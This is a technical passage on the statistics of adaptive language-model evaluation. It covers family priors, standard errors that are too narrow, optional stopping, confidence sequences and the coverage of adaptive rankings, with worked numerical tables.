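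Suppose two models answer the same 30 Rasch questions, all of difficulty 0, and give identical answers, 15 right and 15 wrong. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0 for both. Because one belongs to the strong family and the other to the weak family, their priors have means of +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total information is 7.5 and the prior precision is 1/0.5² = 4, so each prior has a weight of 4/11.5, or 35%. The models therefore score +0.35 and −0.35, a difference of about 0.7.

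The priors can also give two models the same score despite a large difference in their answers. If the model from the strong family had got 11 questions right and the model from the weak family 19, both would have a MAP score of exactly 0.

The gap between two models with identical answers depends on the length of the test and the width of the family priors:

| Well-matched Rasch questions | Gap, standard deviation 0.5 | Gap, standard deviation 1 |
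|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries as much information as 16 well-matched Rasch questions. Using results from the model's family in scoring can therefore save more questions than using them to choose where to start, but it does so by substituting other models' results for this model's answers.

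### Whether a family prior is legitimate

The main argument for a family prior is that it gives more accurate scores on average. In the two-family example, the average squared error is 0.087 with family priors and 0.120 with the common prior, a reduction of 28%. Defenders can add that the common prior also treats a model as a typical member of a group, and that the group of all models is not obviously a better choice than the model's own family. A company that wants to choose a model cheaply, and cares only about choosing well on average, has good reason to use everything it knows.

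That gain depends on the family prior being right. After 30 well-matched questions, the prior gives a smaller expected squared error than maximum likelihood only for models within 0.8 of the family average, or about 89% of the family if the prior is accurate. A previously weak developer's first strong model would probably fall outside that range. A family's models can range from very small to very large, so a realistic prior based on family alone might need to be much wider than 0.5, which would reduce the gain. The evaluator could narrow the prior by including the model's size, but would then have to estimate the effect of size from few models.

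Scores that depend on a prior also treat developers unequally, even if the prior is accurate. If two models give the same answers but one scores lower because of its developer's earlier models, that developer can reasonably complain. Such a score is also a poor way for a new developer to prove itself, because it partly reflects the developer's reputation. Accuracy on average does not resolve this complaint if the test is meant to certify what a particular model did.

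Readers may also count a model family's reputation twice. Suppose a reader already expects the weak family's models to average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and treats the published score of −0.35 as new evidence, even though that score already includes the same prior. Combining the two gives −0.52, when the prior and the model's answers together support only −0.35. If the score is published without the family prior, readers can add their own expectations without counting them twice.

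A prior based on the previous checkpoint is particularly risky for monitoring safety. Suppose each checkpoint's scoring prior is centred on the last published score, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each test provides 7.5 units of information. If a change in training lowers the model's safety by one unit, the next score will fall by only 0.65 on average, understating the drop by about a third when a warning would be most useful. If the model stays at the lower level, the score's total drop will average 0.88 at the following test and 0.96 at the one after.

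For a public ranking or a safety decision, the objections seem to outweigh the gain in average accuracy. The evaluator can still use each model's background to choose its starting difficulty, then score all models with the same prior or by maximum likelihood. The evaluator can also report a family-adjusted estimate beside that score for readers who want the best prediction, provided it comes with the mean and standard deviation of its prior.

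## Whether the reported margin of error can be trusted

An adaptive test usually reports a standard error with its score, and many tests stop once that number is small enough. The usual formula for the standard error leaves out several sources of error, so a test that relies on it can stop too early and report too narrow a margin. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look clear can make the margin even less reliable.

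### What the formula leaves out

The usual standard error is

SE = 1 / √(Σ I)

where the sum adds up the Fisher information of the items asked, calculated at the estimated ability. A 95% interval then runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a Bayesian score, the analyst can add the prior's own information, 1/σ₀², to the sum, which gives approximately the standard deviation of the posterior.

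This formula measures only how much the score would vary if a model of the same ability answered the same items again. It treats the item parameters as exact, so in the earlier example of 20 items with overestimated discriminations, it gave a standard error of 0.30 when the true value was 0.45. It also assumes that the response model fits. The language model that was good at maths and poor at history had an estimated ability of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.20, which did not reflect its weakness in history.

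Even when the item parameters and the response model are right, an interval around a Bayesian score is more reliable for some language models than for others. The next table gives exact results for a fixed test of 30 Rasch items, all of difficulty 0, scored by MAP with a standard normal prior. Coverage is how often the interval contains the true ability over repeated tests.

| True ability | Coverage of the 95% interval |
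|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 58% |

Averaged over models drawn from the prior, the reported interval contains the true score about 95% of the time. It does so less often for unusually strong or weak models, because the prior pulls their estimated scores, and the interval with them, towards the centre.

### Questions that share a topic

The formula adds up the information from each item as if every answer were separate evidence. But a language model trained on a lot of organic chemistry may do better on every organic chemistry question than its ability predicts. The second such question then adds less information than the first.

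To see how much less, take the difference between each answer and its predicted chance of being right, called the residual, and write ρ for the average correlation between the residuals of two items at a fixed ability. Suppose n items each provide information I. If the items are independent, the weighted sum of residuals that determines the ability estimate has variance nI. Correlation adds ρI for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of items, so the variance becomes nI(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The information that the test really provides is therefore

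nI / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches I/ρ, so the test cannot provide more information than 1/ρ independent items would. The table shows the effect on the standard error for well-matched Rasch items.

| Items | Usual formula | True value, ρ = 0.001 | True value, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance in a test of 1,000 questions but hardly changes it in a test of 45. With a correlation of 0.01, increasing the test from 400 questions to 1,000 adds almost no precision.

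Adaptive selection can make the dependence between items worse by drawing them from a few topics. Suppose a bank has 20 equally large topics, with a correlation of 0.05 between items on the same topic and none between items on different topics. Among 45 randomly chosen items, the average correlation is about 0.0025, and the true standard error is 0.31. If adaptive selection instead picks 45 items from a single topic because they are the most discriminating, the true standard error is 0.53. The formula gives a standard error of 0.30 in both cases.

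Evaluators can't easily correct for this, because ρ is hard to estimate. Even with 100 calibration models whose abilities were known exactly, an estimate of ρ from 200 items would have a standard error of about 0.0009, too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.001 from zero. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the abilities too. If they do so by maximum likelihood from the same answers, each model's residuals on a Rasch test sum to zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, regardless of the true value of ρ. Estimating ability from a separate set of items avoids this. A cruder check is to score the model on each topic separately and see whether the estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain.

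### Whether the reason for stopping matters

If the decision to stop depends only on the recorded answers, it drops out of the likelihood and the posterior, just as the choice of questions does. An analyst who relies on either will therefore draw the same conclusion from the same 45 answers, whether the evaluator planned to ask 45 questions or stopped there because the result looked clear. But an analyst who wants an interval to contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests has to account for how the evaluator decided when to stop.

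Take again the developer who agreed to extra safeguards for any model with an ability above 2, and suppose that a new model's ability is exactly 2. The evaluator computes a 95% interval by maximum likelihood at equally spaced points in a long test, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 2. Under the normal approximation, the chance of wrongly excluding it grows with the number of looks:

| Looks at the data | Chance of wrongly excluding 2 |
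|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of looks, the evaluator is certain to exclude the true value eventually.

A Bayesian can reply that hardly any model has an ability exactly at the threshold. If models really are drawn from the prior, the posterior probabilities are correct no matter when the test stops. Of all the models that an evaluator declares to be above 2 with a posterior probability of at least 97.5%, at least 97.5% really are above 2. This guarantee holds over a long series of ordinary models. It offers little assurance about a single unusual model, and even less when the test stops early, because the prior has more weight in a short test.

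The harm from checking results repeatedly also depends on the stopping rule. For example, the ranking rule of Balkır and colleagues amounts to repeating a significance test. Its claims at 95% confidence were still right 99% of the time, but that figure averages over many pairs of models that are far apart. The risk of a wrong claim is greatest for pairs that are almost equal.

Stopping at a target standard error is safer in a Rasch test with well-matched items, because each answer adds about 0.25 units of information whether it is right or wrong, so the length of the test is nearly fixed in advance. It is riskier when the standard error depends heavily on the answers. For a plain average over random questions, analysts usually calculate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n questions so far that were answered correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 90% has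 a 35% chance of getting the first ten questions right. Its calculated standard error is then zero, and a test that may stop after ten questions reports an accuracy of 100% with a margin of error of zero. With a minimum of 30 questions, this still happens in 4% of tests.

### Intervals that hold whenever the test stops

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each answer. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, so the evaluator can check the interval after each answer and stop for any reason. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Group-sequential designs also correct for repeated checks, but only if the schedule of checks is fixed in advance.

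One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible value. To test the claim that a model's accuracy is 50%, the evaluator starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 1.5 after each right answer to a random question, and halves it after each wrong one. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Eight right answers in a row bring it to 25.6, so the evaluator rejects 50%. The interval contains every value the evaluator has not yet rejected this way. An ordinary two-sided test would have rejected 50% after six right answers in a row, so being able to stop at any time requires more questions.

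The same reasoning works for ability in an adaptive test. The evaluator keeps in the interval every ability whose posterior density has stayed above one twentieth of its prior density throughout the test. Over repeated tests, the chance of ever dropping the true ability is at most 5%, whatever prior the evaluator chose and however past answers determined the questions and the stopping point. A bad prior only makes the interval wider. In a Rasch test with a standard normal prior, this interval needs about 110 well-matched items to become as narrow as an ordinary 95% interval is after 45, if the estimate is at the prior mean. It needs about 160 if the estimate is two units away. The guarantee requires correct item parameters and independent items.

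*CELEUS* and Hsu and Shekhar instead build confidence sequences for accuracy from questions drawn at random with known probabilities, so their theory does not require the response model to be correct. *CELEUS* estimates the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited number of questions of the same kind, so it widens its intervals slightly to allow for the limited size of the question pool. The next table gives the median number of graded answers needed for a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive, and AG News asks for the topic of a news story.

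| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Standard betting method | *CELEUS*, random draws and no predictions | *CELEUS*, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method requires 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than the standard betting method. More than half of that saving comes from making better use of the answers already graded, which even the simpler version does without predictions or selective sampling. An evaluator who fixed the number of questions in advance and checked the result only once would need at most about 1,540 random questions for an interval of the same width. Sequential monitoring therefore requires at least twice as many graded answers here, even with the full method.

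A simulation in *CELEUS* shows why such care is needed. It tests an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which divides the questions into groups and narrows its interval as it learns better groups. Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes that the groups are fixed, but its working version learns them from the same answers it uses for the interval. Its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

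Hsu and Shekhar do not claim an overall saving. In their simulations with 500 questions, no rule for choosing questions was best in every case, but a betting method with equal sampling probabilities was competitive for all five kinds of simulated model. The performance of a method based on likelihood ratios dropped more when the new model differed from its predecessors, because that method relies more directly on the predictions.

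The theorem covers every possible accuracy, but the program checks only a grid of a few hundred values, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar warn is not valid in general. Their main comparison has only 16 runs per setting, which is too few to check coverage. A method that missed the true accuracy 5% of the time would still show no misses in 44% of sets of 16 independent runs. *CELEUS* also uses a grid in its experiments, though its appendix describes a conservative version that keeps the guarantee.

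Estimating a margin for each topic as well as for the whole benchmark widens the overall margin further. In a simple case where topics are equally important and equally variable, Hait shows that combining separate confidence sequences for J topics gives an overall interval at least √J times as wide as one built from pooled answers, or at least twice as wide with four topics. Pooling is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who needs only the overall figure.

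### Adaptive sampling with a response model that does not fit

Confidence sequences account for repeated looks at the data, but adaptive selection can also make an interval unreliable at a fixed stopping point if the response model is wrong. The clearest measurements of this problem come from rankings based on human preferences, where people see two models' responses and pick the better one. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated such a ranking of ten models, with another language model's scores in place of human choices. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as the Rasch model except that the opponent's strength replaces the item's difficulty.

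In each of 1,000 trials, a platform collected 10,000 comparisons. It chose the pair of models at random for one in ten comparisons and by one of four rules for the rest. Sargent and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for the difference in score between each pair of models. The table gives the coverage for the worst of the 45 pairs, with and without weights that correct for the sampling probabilities.

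| How the platform picked most pairs | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five leading models | 40% | 88% |
| Favouring models with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Rule published by Chatbot Arena in 2024 | 88% | 88% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |

With 45 intervals and 1,000 trials, chance alone would put the lowest figure at about 88% even if every interval had its full 90% coverage, so the 88% is not a sign of failure. In a related experiment, coverage without weights got steadily worse as the platform picked fewer pairs at random. The 2024 rule did little damage because it spreads comparisons almost evenly.

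This is consistent with the proof that selection cancels from the likelihood, because that proof assumes a correct response model. Here no single set of scores fits all the pairs, so the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the platform compares most often. More comparisons then narrow the interval around the wrong value. The same error can occur in an adaptive ability test when its response model doesn't fit, though its size would differ.

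Adaptive sampling still helps after reweighting. When Sargent and colleagues chose pairs using a rule aimed at finding the best model, the reweighted analysis correctly identified that model with confidence in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for random pairs. Their full method, PP-Rank, adds an automated judge's predictions and reached 74%. But PP-Rank requires every pair to have some chance of selection, which rules out always choosing the most informative item. Its guarantee also applies to large samples at an end point fixed in advance, so it does not cover stopping whenever the ranking looks settled.

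### Stopping on a Bayesian interval

*Knowing When to Stop*, an August 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, takes the Bayesian side of the stopping dispute. Its program, optstop, decides when to stop repeating a question and when to stop testing a model on a task, but it doesn't choose the questions. It stops when the Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further answers are barely narrowing it. In the second case, the final margin can be wider than the evaluator asked for.

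The main validation used nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, or about 2,000 trials. The program ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, using 97% intervals and a target width of 5 percentage points. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The shortened and full results differed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

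These are large savings with small errors, but the comparison does not show how often the reported interval contains the true value. The shortened run is part of the full run, so a chance error in one tends to appear in the other, and nine settings are too few to estimate how often a 97% interval misses. The shortest run stopped after 54 trials, so it included at most 54 of the 200 questions. A model that fails on 1% of attempts would have a 58% chance of showing no failures in 54 independent trials.

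To avoid missing rare events, optstop is more cautious when estimated performance falls below 1%. No setting in the main validation was low enough to trigger this safeguard, which the paper tests separately. Optstop has no equivalent safeguard near 100%. If an evaluator scores a safe refusal as 1 and a harmful answer as 0, rare harmful answers produce performance just below 100%, so optstop applies no extra caution. Reversing the scoring would make the safeguard apply.

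### What a report should state

To judge the margin of error, a reader needs the exact rules for choosing questions and for stopping the test. The selection rule should include any random draws and their probabilities. The stopping rule should include the minimum and maximum test length and how often the evaluator checked whether to stop. If the test stopped at a standard error of 0.3, for example, the evaluator should report whether that figure includes information from the prior. The evaluator should also report the prior, since the same interval can be reliable for an average model and unreliable for an exceptional one.

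An evaluator needs to estimate the uncertainty in the item parameters separately. One way is to resample the calibration models with replacement, refit the items, rescore the same answers, and repeat this many times. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the usual standard error is 0.3, the combined error is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. This accounts for chance in which models were used for calibration, but not for the error that can arise when a new model differs from all of them.

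The most useful figure is measured coverage, which is how often the reported interval for accuracy contains a model's full-benchmark accuracy. To measure it, the evaluator can leave some models out of the calibration and replay the whole adaptive test on their stored answers with its real stopping rule. Using the whole-bank ability estimate as the truth would hide errors in the item parameters, because the adaptive estimate would share them. If true coverage is 95%, the measured figure has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 38 held-out models and 1.1 with 400. Li and colleagues held out at least 386 models per benchmark, enough to measure overall coverage well. The report should also give coverage separately for the strongest models, after calibrating only on weaker ones, because a good overall figure can hide failures there.
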